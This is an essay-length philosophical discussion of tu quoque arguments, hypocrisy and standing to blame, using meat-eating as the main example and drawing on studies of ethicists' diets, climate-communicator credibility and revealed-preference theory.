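# Tu quoque reasoning and whether hypocrisy should change which value is endorsed

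## The gap between what people profess and what they do

Tu quoque (Latin for "you too") is a reply that rejects or deflects a claim because the speaker's conduct conflicts with it. Logic textbooks usually class it as an ad hominem fallacy, which attacks the person making a claim instead of the claim. For example, a woman says that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, but she eats it most days. A friend who often has dinner with her concludes from her conduct that eating it is not wrong.

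His reasoning follows a standard pattern, which Aikin (2008) sets out in three steps in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*: someone recommends a course of action for a stated reason; she does not follow it herself; so the reason is false, or the course is not worth following. The woman's conduct conflicts with her stated ideal (a standard that a person or group professes, whether or not they meet it), but her assertions may all be consistent with one another. Conduct that is settled and shared across a group is also a practice, as eating meat is in most countries.

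Her position is not far-fetched. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about their moral views and behaviour. *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel 2015) reports that 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same share as in the other groups. These percentages do not by themselves show how many ethicists eat what they condemn, since the 37% could in principle all come from the 40% who did not rate it as bad. Still, the ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, with no detectable difference in what they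 ate.

Public surveys also suggest this gap, though less directly. According to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, 49% of US adults in a 2017 poll supported a ban on factory farming, though only around 1% of people in the country appear to be vegetarians. Rethink Priorities finds such answers surprising, and a respondent could support the ban while intending to keep eating meat from other farms. Buttlar and Pauer (2026), in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, cite a representative German sample in which 66.8% of meat-eaters reported feeling conflicted about eating meat, though feeling conflicted is much weaker than judging it wrong.

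### Six explanations of the gap

The friend has seen only a mismatch between what the woman professes and what she does. At least six different things could explain it, and they reflect on her differently.

Hypocrisy is the kind of gap most people think of first. A hypocrite professes an ideal and presents herself as living by it, while regularly failing to do so. Aikin insists that the failure must be a stable habit and that the person must hold herself up as a model. A woman would qualify if she let her colleagues admire her for eating no factory-farmed meat but regularly ate it at home. Philosophers disagree about what is central to the vice. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes a long tradition that ties hypocrisy to pretence from another that ties it to seeking exceptions for oneself.

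Ordinary speakers use the word "hypocrite" more freely. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, gave 959 psychology students short stories and asked whether the person in each was a hypocrite. When a teacher told his students not to smoke but was open about smoking himself, 38.9% called him a hypocrite. That rose to 71.4% when he kept quiet about his smoking and to 90.3% when he lied about it. In another story, an unmarried woman said premarital sex was wrong but was open about having it, and 72.7% called her a hypocrite. So many people would probably also call a woman a hypocrite if she condemned eating meat while openly eating it.

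Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against a standard one sincerely holds. In this case, the woman at the counter judges that she ought to buy the lentils, but buys the sausages and regrets it. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) gives the similar example of a gambler who believes gambling is wrong, gambles now and then, and feels guilty each time. The paper argues that every case people call hypocrisy is either deception or weakness of will.

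Aikin and Aaltola differ on how often someone can act against a professed value before weakness of will stops being a convincing explanation. Aikin imagines someone who calls meat-eating wrong and then eats a plate of ribs at a famous barbecue. He thinks a single lapse leaves her sincerity intact, whereas a stable habit, such as eating meat most days, would count against it. Aaltola (2019) is more generous in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, where "omnivore's akrasia" covers people who think certain animal products morally indefensible but keep consuming them when alternatives are available. Part of the disagreement may be about what the term "weakness of will" is for. Contemporary philosophers have mostly studied single weak-willed acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, but a diet involves many acts over time.

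When people change their minds, what they say now may conflict with what they did earlier. The woman ate factory-farmed meat for years, read something last night, and today said for the first time that eating it is wrong. In Aikin's example, an opponent objects that an atheist was once an altar boy, which is not an inconsistency if that was thirty years ago. The order of events seems to matter to onlookers too. Alicke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged someone less hypocritical for professing a value after acting against it than before, apparently because they took the later statement as a sign of reform.

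She may also be ignorant of her own conduct. Perhaps she buys meat with a green field on the label and does not know that it came from a factory farm. Such ignorance looks common, though the figures come from advocacy groups with a stake in them. The ASPCA, an American animal-welfare charity, reports in *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems* that about 65% of respondents to its survey did not know whether the eggs they usually bought involved the killing of male chicks. Mercy For Animals, a campaigning group, reports a poll in which nearly three-quarters of US adults said they usually bought "humane" products, and claims that 99% of animal products come from factory farms. A woman who takes care not to read the label is less innocent than one who was misled by it, and Aaltola cites a study in which 27–28% of people deliberately avoided information that might disturb their meat-eating.

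A tacit exception is an unstated limit on a rule that its holders would recognise if asked. When the woman says "It is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat", she may always have meant "for anyone who can get something else", and the canteen where she eats most days may offer nothing else. In Aikin's example, a small boy protests that his father sends him to bed at half past seven but stays up much later himself, though the rule was about how much sleep small children need. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* describes a person who thinks smoking marijuana is immoral except to relieve the pain of certain illnesses, and who has such an illness. These exceptions are genuine because the speaker would have granted them to anybody beforehand. An exception that the speaker thinks up when caught, and allows to nobody else, looks more like the exception-seeking that some philosophers take hypocrisy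 to be.

The remaining case is the justified trade-off, in which the ideal applies to her but she overrides it for something more important. She might be nursing a father who will eat only his usual meals, and only in company, and judge that his health matters more for now. Unlike someone with a tacit exception, she thinks the rule still applies and that something bad happens each time she breaks it. Alicke and colleagues mention the everyday example of an honest person who tells a small lie to avoid hurting a friend.

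### Four questions the friend runs together

Whichever explanation is right, the friend has concluded "it is not wrong" directly from "she eats it," skipping four separate questions.

1. Is the value correct? In other words, is it in fact wrong to eat factory-farmed meat?
2. Does she hold it? Holding a value is a fact about a person's psychology, and people can hold mistaken ones.
3. May she blame others by it? Philosophers call this entitlement standing to blame, and a critic may lose it even when the criticism is true.
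4. Should an observer who learns from her adopt it? To adopt or endorse a value is to accept it as a standard by which to judge conduct, including one's own.

A value can be correct even if the person professing it does not hold it. For example, a spokesman whom a charity pays to denounce factory farming may say something true without believing it. Someone else may sincerely believe that eating garlic is wicked and never eat it, but her sincerity and consistency do not make eating garlic wicked.

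A person can also lack standing to blame someone even when her criticism is true. Fritz and Miller, in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, state the widely accepted condition that a person has standing to blame someone for violating a norm only if she is not hypocritical about blame for violations of that norm. If the woman fails this condition and scolds her friend for ordering a burger, he can retort "Who are you to blame me?", which *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* (2025) lists among the familiar challenges of moral life. The retort may be a good one, and it gives her a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't affect whether ordering the burger is wrong. If a stranger who eats no meat made the same criticism, the friend would need another answer.

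Two accounts of hypocrisy fit this separation. In *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, Isserow and Klein (2017) take hypocrites to be people who have undermined their claim to moral authority, which they describe as a kind of standing within a particular moral community. In *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, Schaefer notes the oddity that people condemn hypocrisy whether or not they would object to the words or the actions separately. If this is right, being called a hypocrite doesn't indicate whether what someone said was true.

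In a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel, an ethics professor tells her class that eating meat is wrong and then goes to the cafeteria for a cheeseburger. A student asks whether it is all right for him to order one too. She replies that it would be wrong, and that it is wrong for her as well. Her answer may be maddening, but it is coherent because she applies the same standard to both of them and admits that she is breaking it.

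The observer's question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the woman's nephew learns much of his morality from her. If she has given him an argument about how pigs live on factory farms, he can examine it without her, but if he has only her word, it matters more to him whether she means it, and her conduct may be evidence of that. A caterer planning her birthday dinner needs to know which value she holds, and he can act on it without endorsing it. So the answers can be evidence for one another, but inferring one from another always takes a further premise, and the friend has supplied none.

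### What can give way

Suppose the woman accepts that her conduct falls short of her ideal, and that neither ignorance nor an exception she had in mind all along explains the gap. She can stop eating the meat. She can drop the ideal and say that eating the meat was never wrong. She can narrow the ideal so that it condemns, for example, only buying such meat when something else costs no more. Or she can keep both the ideal and the habit and admit that she is failing. To others, narrowing the ideal looks like stating an exception she had always assumed, but it changes her belief rather than spelling it out.

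Moral teachers usually ask people to change their conduct, but such change seems to be uncommon. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* infers from the small number of vegetarians that only a tiny proportion of conflicted meat-eaters resolve the conflict by changing their diet. The change does not always last, either. Buttlar and Pauer cite a study in which 51% of the American vegetarian participants had eaten meat since becoming vegetarian, because of cravings, social pressure or not wanting to burden their hosts.

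*Ethical meat*, an article on farm animals, quotes a philosopher's list that is close to this one. It includes changing one's behaviour, adjusting the meaning of one's values and accepting the tension, but adds the option of keeping one's values and adjusting one's perception of the facts. The woman might come to believe that chickens barely suffer, which would seem to close the gap without changing her principle or her diet. If good evidence persuaded her, that would be ordinary learning. But *Why environmentalists eat meat* summarises research suggesting that people who do not bring their behaviour into line with their beliefs change the beliefs to justify the behaviour, for instance by denying that eating meat does harm.

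Leaving both the professed value and the conduct unchanged has defenders, though it sounds like evasion. Schwitzgebel's imaginary professor argues that ethicists who had to live by their conclusions would shy away from demanding ones, and so would reason worse. Schwitzgebel is uneasy about how comfortable she is, and he suspects that a person who takes no steps towards living a doctrine does not fully understand it. A real philosopher who eats meat takes her side in *Confessions of a Cheeseburger Ethicist*. He grants that buying a cheeseburger is unjustified, because the animals' interests plainly outweigh his own. But he argues that it would be a greater mistake to put effort into giving up cheeseburgers if the same effort could do more good elsewhere, such as through donations to animal charities, to which he has given over $10,000. One reader replied that buying even a single factory-farmed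 chicken is quite a big deal, and that giving it up would rank high in impact for the effort involved.

An AI system that learns values from people faces the same choice, because its data may contain both what the woman says and what she buys. If it goes by her purchases, as some economists do when they infer preferences from consumer choices regardless of what people say, it will treat her as content with factory farming. If it goes by her words, it may hold her to a rule whose exceptions she never stated.

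## When "you do it too" is a fallacy and when it has force

The friend's argument fails because both premises are about the woman, while the conclusion is about the meat. *The Truth about Hypocrisy*, a 2008 popular article in Scientific American, gives an extreme case: even if every animal-rights activist secretly ate meat, eating meat might still be wrong.

Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, doubted that anyone would find many real examples of a person inferring that a principle is false from one advocate's failure to follow it. Yet people who receive moral instruction from someone who ignores it have what she calls a "gut reaction", sometimes close to rage, and so do philosophers who know that textbooks call tu quoque a fallacy. In one of her cases, outdoor workers for the city of Calgary, Canada, went on strike for seven weeks in 1978 and settled for a rise of 7.5–8%,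 after aldermen told them that wages had to stay low to control inflation. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a rise of 48%. The workers were furious, but Govier doesn't think their point was that inflation had never mattered.

Govier suggests a more careful argument that people in this position may have in mind. The aldermen do not follow their own principle, so they do not take it seriously. Others therefore need not take their advocacy of it seriously. So whatever reason people may have for following the principle, it does not at present come from the aldermen. She admits that none of these steps is deductively tight. But the conclusion is much weaker than the friend's, because it leaves open that somebody else could give excellent reasons for wage restraint.

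Whether "you do it too" is a fallacy depends on how "fallacy" is defined. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* starts from a later definition of Govier's, that a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning that is both common and deceptive, and argues that a move which is sometimes legitimate cannot be one. On that view, the friend has argued badly, but "you do it too" isn't a fallacy in general. Asking what each version of the reply could establish is more useful, and Aikin's 2008 paper separates the versions by what they attack.

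### Doubts about the speaker

Aikin's sincerity version attacks the speaker's authority. A father tells his son not to smoke, and the son points out that the father smokes. The son's reply, spelled out, is as follows.

1. The father recommends not smoking, because it is unhealthy and addictive.
2. The father smokes.
3. So he is insincere about the recommendation, the reasons or both.
4. Nobody is an authority on a matter without being sincere about it.
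5. So the father is not a legitimate authority on smoking.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone, because they do not mention what the father believes. Aikin supplies a principle he calls "actions speak louder than words". According to this principle, if someone says that people ought to do something for a certain reason but fails to act accordingly, then either he does not really hold that view or he really holds the opposite one. Without qualification, the principle is false, because weak-willed people break standards they sincerely hold. Aikin regards the principle as a weak point in the argument and adds three conditions to the charge.

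The circumstances must be similar. They are not in the case of the small boy's bedtime, because adults need less sleep. The boy may not know this, and Aikin thinks his complaint is reasonable from his point of view, since it gives the father a chance to explain the rule. The smoking father has no such explanation, because cigarettes are bad for him too. In *Attacking authority*, Matthews discusses a mother who drinks alcohol but tells off her teenager for drinking it. Her behavior doesn't conflict with the claim in dispute, which is that teenagers should not drink. Her son can make her look inconsistent only by quietly replacing that claim with the claim that nobody should drink.

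The failure must also be a regular habit. Aikin's vegetarian at the barbecue can reply that the taste of the ribs makes the principle hard to keep but doesn't make eating them all right. Aikin doesn't say how many lapses it takes for this reply to stop working, only that the number varies with the vice.

Lastly, the words and the conduct must be close in time, and the conduct must be the speaker's own mature choice. The atheist who was once an altar boy meets neither condition, since his parents probably chose his church. Aikin points out that everyday accusations of hypocrisy include the time condition, in phrases like "then turning right around".

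The smoking father seems to meet all three conditions, which creates a difficulty for Aikin. A father who smokes a pack a day regularly breaks his own rule, yet he may mean what he says and smoke because he is addicted. Matthews treats an addict who warns others as weak-willed rather than hypocritical, and thinks the addiction gives him more authority on the subject. So a regular habit is not enough to establish insincerity. The son would also have to rule out other explanations of the habit, and conduct is only one kind of evidence about what a person values.

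Suppose he does rule them out, and his father does not care whether anybody smokes. The son has lost one source of advice, but he still has no reason to think smoking is safe, and he could ask a doctor. Aikin himself finds it troubling that a boy who ignored the advice would be worse off for it. Losing a source matters more when the listener has no other evidence, as with the nephew who has only his aunt's word that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

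Even when a speaker offers an argument that listeners can inspect, rather than just his word, Aikin thinks the speaker's insincerity can count as evidence about the argument's quality. He accepts that people often bring up hypocrisy when they are losing the argument, and that the habit makes public debate hostile by punishing people socially for having views. But an insincere speaker may have picked convenient evidence or left out well-known objections, and a listener who is new to the subject would not notice. If the case for a diet is so good, it is reasonable to ask why the person making it does not follow the diet.

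A speaker's hypocrisy seems to be a good reason to check an argument, but a poor reason to reject it. A listener who has checked the evidence herself and found nothing missing no longer needs to consider the speaker's character. Even if the argument is bad, the claim may be true for some other reason.

The competence version does not require the speaker's actions to conflict directly with his advice. In Aikin's example, the father who warns his son about smoking doesn't smoke, but drinks too much and is a womaniser. The son replies that such a man has no business lecturing him. He reasons that smoking, drinking and womanising all belong to one area, which might be called living well, and that someone with a bad enough record in an area is not an authority in it. He concludes that his father is not an authority on smoking.

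Whether the charge has force depends largely on how widely the critic draws the area. Aikin contrasts the drinking father with William Bennett, a former US drug czar who wrote about the virtues and turned out to gamble heavily. Critics asked how such a man could tell anyone to be honest. Aikin thinks this stretches the area too far, because dishonesty and disloyalty are always vices, while gambling is a vice only in excess. Bennett's may not have been excessive at all. It is not clear that the father's drinking discredits him any more than Bennett's gambling does. Heavy drinking seems to have little to do with whether he knows that cigarettes cause disease, though it may bear on whether to ask him about self-control.

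Pointing out an inconsistency more naturally calls a speaker's competence into question when he is relying on his own expertise. Matthews describes an Australian television interview in which a marketing executive spent ten minutes explaining how effectively advertising changes behaviour. Near the end, the interviewer asked whether advertisers shared the blame for the rise in teenage smoking, and the executive denied any real link. Viewers could fairly stop relying on him until he had explained himself. But Matthews notes that he may have been lying instead. In that case he knew his subject well, and his earlier boasts would be evidence that advertising does increase smoking. Viewers can't tell from the contradiction alone whether he was incompetent or lying.

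### Doubts about the proposal

Another of Aikin's versions is aimed at the speaker's proposal. Aikin quotes the conservative critic Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they did not work for the liberals who recommended them. This argument has more steps than the others when applied to the woman.

1. She proposes that people stop eating factory-farmed meat.
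2. Anyone who proposes this thinks that she should do it herself in similar circumstances.
3. Anyone who thinks that she should do something will regularly do it, unless she lacks the means, her circumstances differ or the proposal is not practicable.
4. The woman has the means, and her circumstances are similar.
5. She regularly eats factory-farmed meat.
6. So giving it up is not practicable.
7. If a course of action is not practicable, nobody ought to follow it.
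8. So nobody ought to give up factory-farmed meat.

Step 7 rests on the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that a person ought to do something only if she can do it. The idea is that people are responsible only for what they control. A rule that everyone should save a drowning child would not bind somebody on the other side of the world.

The argument fails earlier, at step 3, because it works by elimination and considers too few explanations. A woman who can afford lentils and is standing in front of them may still buy sausages because she is weak-willed, or because she was insincere all along. Aikin allows for both possibilities when he discusses sincerity, so a critic who uses this version has to rule them out before blaming the proposal. The conclusion also seems false in her case, because some people in similar circumstances do live without meat.

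The word "can" raises a further problem. Aikin reads it as "practicably can", and concedes that the meaning of this is unclear. On a strict reading, the principle is plausible but rarely relevant, since almost nobody is literally unable to stop eating sausages. If "cannot" also covers "would find it very inconvenient", the argument applies much more often, but it is no longer obvious that people are free of obligations they "cannot" meet, since many obligations are very inconvenient.

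An argument of this kind can defeat a demand without showing that the value behind it is mistaken. Suppose the woman lived somewhere with nothing to eat except the meat. "Ought implies can" would release her from the duty to give it up, but the pigs would suffer just as much, and it would still be better if she had an alternative. One person's failure is weak evidence even against the demand. Repeated failure by many people who tried hard would be stronger evidence, and such experience sometimes gives people good reason to revise an ideal.

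### Tu quoque judo

Aikin also describes a counter to the impracticability argument, which he calls "tu quoque judo" because it turns the critic's argument against him. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, campaigns for lower carbon emissions and travels by plane. A critic says that if even Gore cannot do without flying, his proposals are unrealistic. Gore's defender can reply that this difficulty is what Gore was complaining about. Gore knows the issue, has every motive to avoid the charge of hypocrisy and has more means than almost anyone. If he still cannot avoid a large carbon footprint, governments and industry must have done very little to provide alternatives.

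Aikin explains why Gore need not act alone by comparing him with a passenger during a train robbery. If all the passengers rushed the robber, they would overpower him, but one who tried it alone would get shot. A passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political critic, gave a similar defence when Schweizer reported that he held investments in oil companies and military contractors, the kind of business he condemns. Chomsky asked whether he should live in a cabin in Montana. Aikin applies the counter to the smoking father too, since a man who keeps smoking though he thinks it is bad for him is good evidence that smoking is addictive.

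According to Aikin, the counter works only if the speaker's proposal is part of a wider criticism and the speaker fails to follow it because of the very things he criticises. Without the second requirement, the counter would be far too easy to make, because almost any failure could pass as a sign of how serious the problem is. Scientific American gives Eliot Spitzer as an example where the counter fails. He prosecuted prostitution rings as attorney general of New York and later turned out to be a regular client of one. His visits do not support his official opposition to prostitution.

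Gore's case is less clear than Aikin suggests. A shortage of alternatives might explain why a man who gives talks around the country flies, but not why he flies by private jet, as Scientific American reports he does, when he could take scheduled flights. (The magazine gives him credit for buying carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere.) The train robbery also differs from his situation, because a passenger who attacks the robber alone achieves nothing and probably dies, whereas someone who gives up a private jet loses some convenience and reduces emissions slightly, whatever everybody else does. One way to test the counter is to ask whether the speaker would have behaved differently without the obstacle he complains of. The answer may well be yes for the father, who has presumably tried to stop, but it is at least doubtful for Gore and his jet.

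If the woman had been complaining that canteens and supermarkets make factory-farmed meat hard to avoid, eating it in a canteen that serves nothing else would support her complaint, but buying sausages when she could easily have bought lentils would not.

Even where the counter works, it supports only part of what the speaker says. The father's smoking is evidence that cigarettes are addictive, but not that they damage the lungs or that health matters more than pleasure. He needs a claim like these to conclude that his son should not smoke.

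### What the speaker would do

Sometimes someone has done nothing inconsistent, but a critic appeals to what the speaker would say or do in another situation. *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011) examines replies such as "You are against the death penalty now, but you'd change your mind if someone murdered your child."

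According to Anderson and colleagues, this reply depends on an unstated premise that the imagined situation is a better one to judge from than the speaker's actual one. They think this premise is false for the death penalty, because victims tend to overestimate what punishment would be proportionate. They think it is true in other cases, such as when a fan of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, denies that his team plays dirty and someone replies that he wouldn't say so if he weren't a fan. They cite a 1954 study in which Dartmouth and Princeton fans interpreted the same game in ways that favoured their own side. They also accept the reply that politicians who want severe school punishments for minor offences would soften if they understood what the pupils' lives were like.

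In one of Anderson and colleagues' failed examples, a general on trial for firebombing civilian areas says that the enemy would have done the same in her position. The researchers point out that, even if this is true, what someone would probably do under certain conditions is not the same as what she endorses doing. A person can predict that she would do something under pressure and still sincerely think it wrong.

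Christoph Lumer, in a commentary published with the paper, argues that none of these replies can be a good argument. He thinks it is legitimate to point out an inconsistency, because doing so amounts to asking the speaker to make her position coherent, either by withdrawing one of the conflicting claims or, if she has already acted and cannot undo it, by explaining the action. But an inconsistency is not a reason to reject one particular side of it. For practical cases, he adds that even firm defenders of a principle sometimes fail to follow it, and that a principle can be good even if not everyone always follows it.

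Lumer doesn't think the premise about better situations makes the argument work either. If it means that people in the better situation always judge correctly, it is false, because nobody is infallible. If it means only that they judge correctly more often, the critic must already know which judgments are correct to count them, so he has settled the original question in some other way. Lumer also objects that Anderson and colleagues treat strong feeling as a distortion when the topic is the death penalty, but treat empathy as essential when it is school punishment. He thinks sound moral judgment involves considering several people's perspectives and then weighing them calmly, so there may be no single best position to judge from.

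Anderson and colleagues reply with a simpler example. Someone says that Odysseus never gets home in the *Odyssey*, and a friend answers, "if you read to the end, you'd say different." A person who has read the whole book is in a better position to know how it ends, and we can recognize this without begging the question. The example refutes the claim that every such argument begs the question, but it works because anyone can open the book and look. Moral disputes rarely offer a comparable check. In the football case, too, the argument depends little on the supposed inconsistency, since one could simply say that the man is a fan and that fans are biased.

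Lumer's more modest reading therefore seems better for most moral claims. The friend is entitled to ask the woman how what she says fits with what she eats, but his question gives her no reason to change one rather than the other.

### Standing to blame

The friend may instead be complaining that the woman has no right to criticise him. In the Gospel of John, the scribes and Pharisees bring Jesus a woman caught in adultery, whom the law condemns to death by stoning. He tells them that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone, and they leave one by one. Matthews uses the story to illustrate how a charge of inconsistency can remove people's motive to act. The charge doesn't imply that adultery is permissible, and Jesus then tells the woman to sin no more.

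*Casting the First Stone* (2006), an early and influential paper on standing to blame by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, takes its title from this story. Cohen begins with the Israeli ambassador to the United Kingdom, who said on BBC radio in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. He asks whether Israel was in a position to condemn Palestinian terrorism, which is a separate question from whether the terrorism was wrong. He distinguishes two ways a critic can lose that position: by having done something similar or worse, or by sharing responsibility for the act itself. A man who pays someone to steal a car cannot indignantly condemn the theft, even if he has never stolen anything himself.

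Cohen concluded that Israel's condemnation was out of place. A reply with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen lacked standing to condemn the condemnation because his criticism was ungrounded and driven by anger. A third writer could presumably challenge that reply too. None of these challenges would settle whether the killing of civilians was wrong or whether Israel's conduct was wrong.

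Fritz and Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* gives the most detailed explanation of why hypocrites would lose the right to blame others. In its opening example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Suppose Jeff then blames Kate for cheating but does not blame himself. Fritz and Miller would say that he is making an unjustified exception of himself, and so rejecting the impartiality of morality and, with it, the equality of persons. But they think this equality is what gives anyone the right to blame others, so by rejecting it Jeff forfeits his right to blame Kate.

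On this account, Jeff's standing depends on whom he is disposed to blame, not on whether he cheated. He would keep it if he blamed himself as readily as he blames Kate. Likewise, the woman could eat meat every day and still have standing to criticise her friend if she were just as hard on herself. Some philosophers prefer a rival account, on which hypocrites lose standing because they do not take the norm seriously enough. It is less favourable to her, because someone who eats meat most days and feels bad about it may not be taking the norm very seriously. Some also extend the loss of standing to critics who have never broken the norm but would break it in the other person's place, which resembles the replies that Anderson and colleagues examine.

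The last step in Fritz and Miller's argument may be the weakest. People do not usually lose a right by rejecting its basis. A man who sincerely denies that people are equal is still everyone's equal, and keeps his right to a fair trial. It isn't obvious why the right to blame should be different. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All (2024)* defends the account against philosophers who deny that rejecting moral equality makes hypocrites lose their standing to blame.

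Other philosophers are sceptical of the whole idea. Macalester Bell (2013) denied that people must be free of a fault to blame others for it, and challenged defenders of standing to explain what makes hypocritical blame uniquely objectionable. Blame can alert people to a wrong or prompt them to change even when the person expressing it is no better. Daniela Dover (2019) questioned the assumption that criticism must be either a punishment or a lesson. If it can also be part of a conversation in which people work out together how to live, then sharing a fault need not disqualify anyone from taking part. This seems to fit the woman and her friend fairly well, since they often eat together and both eat meat.

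The two sides disagree about what a critic may do or say, but neither thinks that whether an act is wrong depends on who criticises it. Even if Jeff has no standing to blame Kate, she has still cheated, and the examiners have the same reason to cancel her score and an equally good reason to cancel his.

### How listeners respond

People who hear about a speaker's conduct may not separate these questions. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) tested this in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, using 3,646 American adults recruited online in May 2017. Each participant read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications advised his audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. He also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or new nuclear power stations.

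The two versions of the story differed only at question time, when someone asked how much energy the researcher used at home. In one, he had a modest house with a low energy bill, green electricity and efficient appliances. In the other, he had a large house with a high bill and had not switched to green electricity or efficient appliances. Six policies and two houses made twelve stories, and Attari and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one.

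Participants rated their support for the policy from 1 to 5. They also responded to six statements about the researcher's credibility, which Attari and colleagues combined into a score between −1 and +1. The average credibility score was +0.51 for the researcher with the modest house and +0.07 for the one with the large house. Support for his policy was about 0.2 points lower when he had the large house, except for renewable energy, where the difference was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

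The fall in credibility is large, but it is unclear exactly what it measures. Two of the six statements were that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice and that he had good reasons for his behaviour. A participant who disagreed with those two might have been describing the story accurately. In principle, changes in these two answers could account for the whole difference between the averages, though the other four statements concerned matters such as his sincerity and the quality of his advice.

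The policy ratings avoid this problem, and they suggest that a speaker's hypocrisy can reduce support for the proposal as well as trust in the speaker. A researcher's heating bill has almost no bearing on whether nuclear power stations should replace coal. But the drop was modest, at 0.2 on a five-point scale, and it doesn't prove that the participants committed a fallacy. If they relied on the researcher's judgment because they could not assess the policy themselves, it was reasonable to rely on him a little less once they doubted his sincerity. The study's questions gave no sign that anyone took the scientist's big house as evidence that global warming had stopped.

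Attari and colleagues also report that credibility and policy support were much more strongly associated than this. Of the 34 participants who read about a carbon tax and scored the researcher's credibility below −0.5, 26 opposed the tax, whereas 69 of the 81 who scored him above +0.75 supported it. But people who already dislike carbon taxes may well think less of a scientist who recommends one, so these figures do not show how much his credibility changed people's minds. The sample was also more liberal and better educated than the American public, and Attari and colleagues note that they measured what people said they supported, not what they did.

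In a second study, 1,772 participants read about a researcher who had flown a lot or used a lot of energy at home. Attari and colleagues randomly varied whether he had since cut back completely, partly or not at all. His credibility stayed low if he had not changed, but even partial reform restored it to about the level of a researcher whose footprint had always been low. For home energy, partial reform meant efficient light bulbs and different thermostat settings. The participants seem to have applied something like Aikin's condition about time, judging him by what he does now.

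Participants were less consistent about which conduct counted. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, which looks back on this research, reports that they reacted more strongly to a researcher's energy use at home than to his flying, even though flying contributes far more to his carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse the flights because they think the job requires them. If so, the participants made much the same allowance for the researcher that Aikin makes for Gore.

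## What conduct shows about the values a person holds

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke wrote, "I have always thought the actions of men the best interpreters of their thoughts." He was arguing against the view that everyone is born with certain moral principles. Defenders of that view had to explain why so many people break the principles, and one possible answer was that these people still accept them silently. Locke's remark was his reply to that answer, and he added that some people also deny the principles openly.

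Locke would conclude from the woman's dinners only that she does not really think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, which is a more modest inference than the friend's. Her dinners are clearly relevant to what she thinks, but his remark, like the "actions speak louder than words" principle, needs an exception for weakness of will. Conduct may also be a poor interpreter of someone's thoughts even if it is the best one available, so the question is how much her conduct shows and which parts of it show the most.

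### Choices and preferences

Economists also infer what people prefer from what they choose. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to remove "utility" from economics, since most economists thought nobody could measure it, and to work from observable choices instead. Schwarz describes the usual method in *Objects of revealed preference*. If someone is disposed to choose X when Y is available, the economist says that she prefers X to Y. If her choices are consistent enough, they can be represented by a utility function, a rule that assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists can then use the function to predict her choices among options they have not yet seen her face.

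Relying on what people do rather than what they say works well for many purposes. Unlike stating an opinion, buying something costs money, so a supermarket deciding how many sausages to order should look at last month's sales rather than an opinion poll about factory farming. Difficulties start when someone treats those sales as a record of what customers value.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, one of the consistency conditions, rules out choosing X when Y is available on one occasion and Y when X is available on another. Dietrich and List point out that a polite person breaks it. Suppose a guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, he takes the medium one. At the next party there are only a medium and a small slice, so he takes the small one. His choices "reveal" first that he prefers medium to small and then the opposite, although he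 has followed one simple rule throughout. An economist could restore consistency by treating "the medium slice when it is the largest" as a separate option. But she would need to know about his manners to think of doing so, and she was supposed to learn what he cares about from his choices.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a more general objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". People sometimes act from what he called commitment, choosing something they expect to leave them worse off because they think they should. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the smaller one, so the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy had chosen, an observer who saw only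 his choice would have mistaken his commitment for a preference for small apples.

Habit and constraint also separate choices from values. While commitment can lead someone to act on a value at the expense of what she enjoys, habit and constraint can keep the woman from acting on hers. She may pick up the same sausages every Thursday out of habit, without considering her values, and a canteen that serves only meat leaves her little choice.

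Choices also depend on beliefs. Philosophers of economics give the example of a diner who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, which hardly shows that he likes eating wasabi that way. Something similar, though less obvious, may happen with meat. Aaltola describes "dissociation", in which people stop connecting meat with the animal it came from, and notes that shops contribute to this by selling meat with few traces of heads, hair, eyes or blood. If the woman isn't thinking of a pig when she buys sausages, her purchase is weak evidence of how much she thinks a pig's suffering matters.

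Some economists accept all of this and reply that they use "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern of choices. Such an economist can still use the word in its everyday sense, to describe her state of mind, when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. The reply is coherent, but it makes revealed preference irrelevant to Locke's question, which was about people's thoughts.

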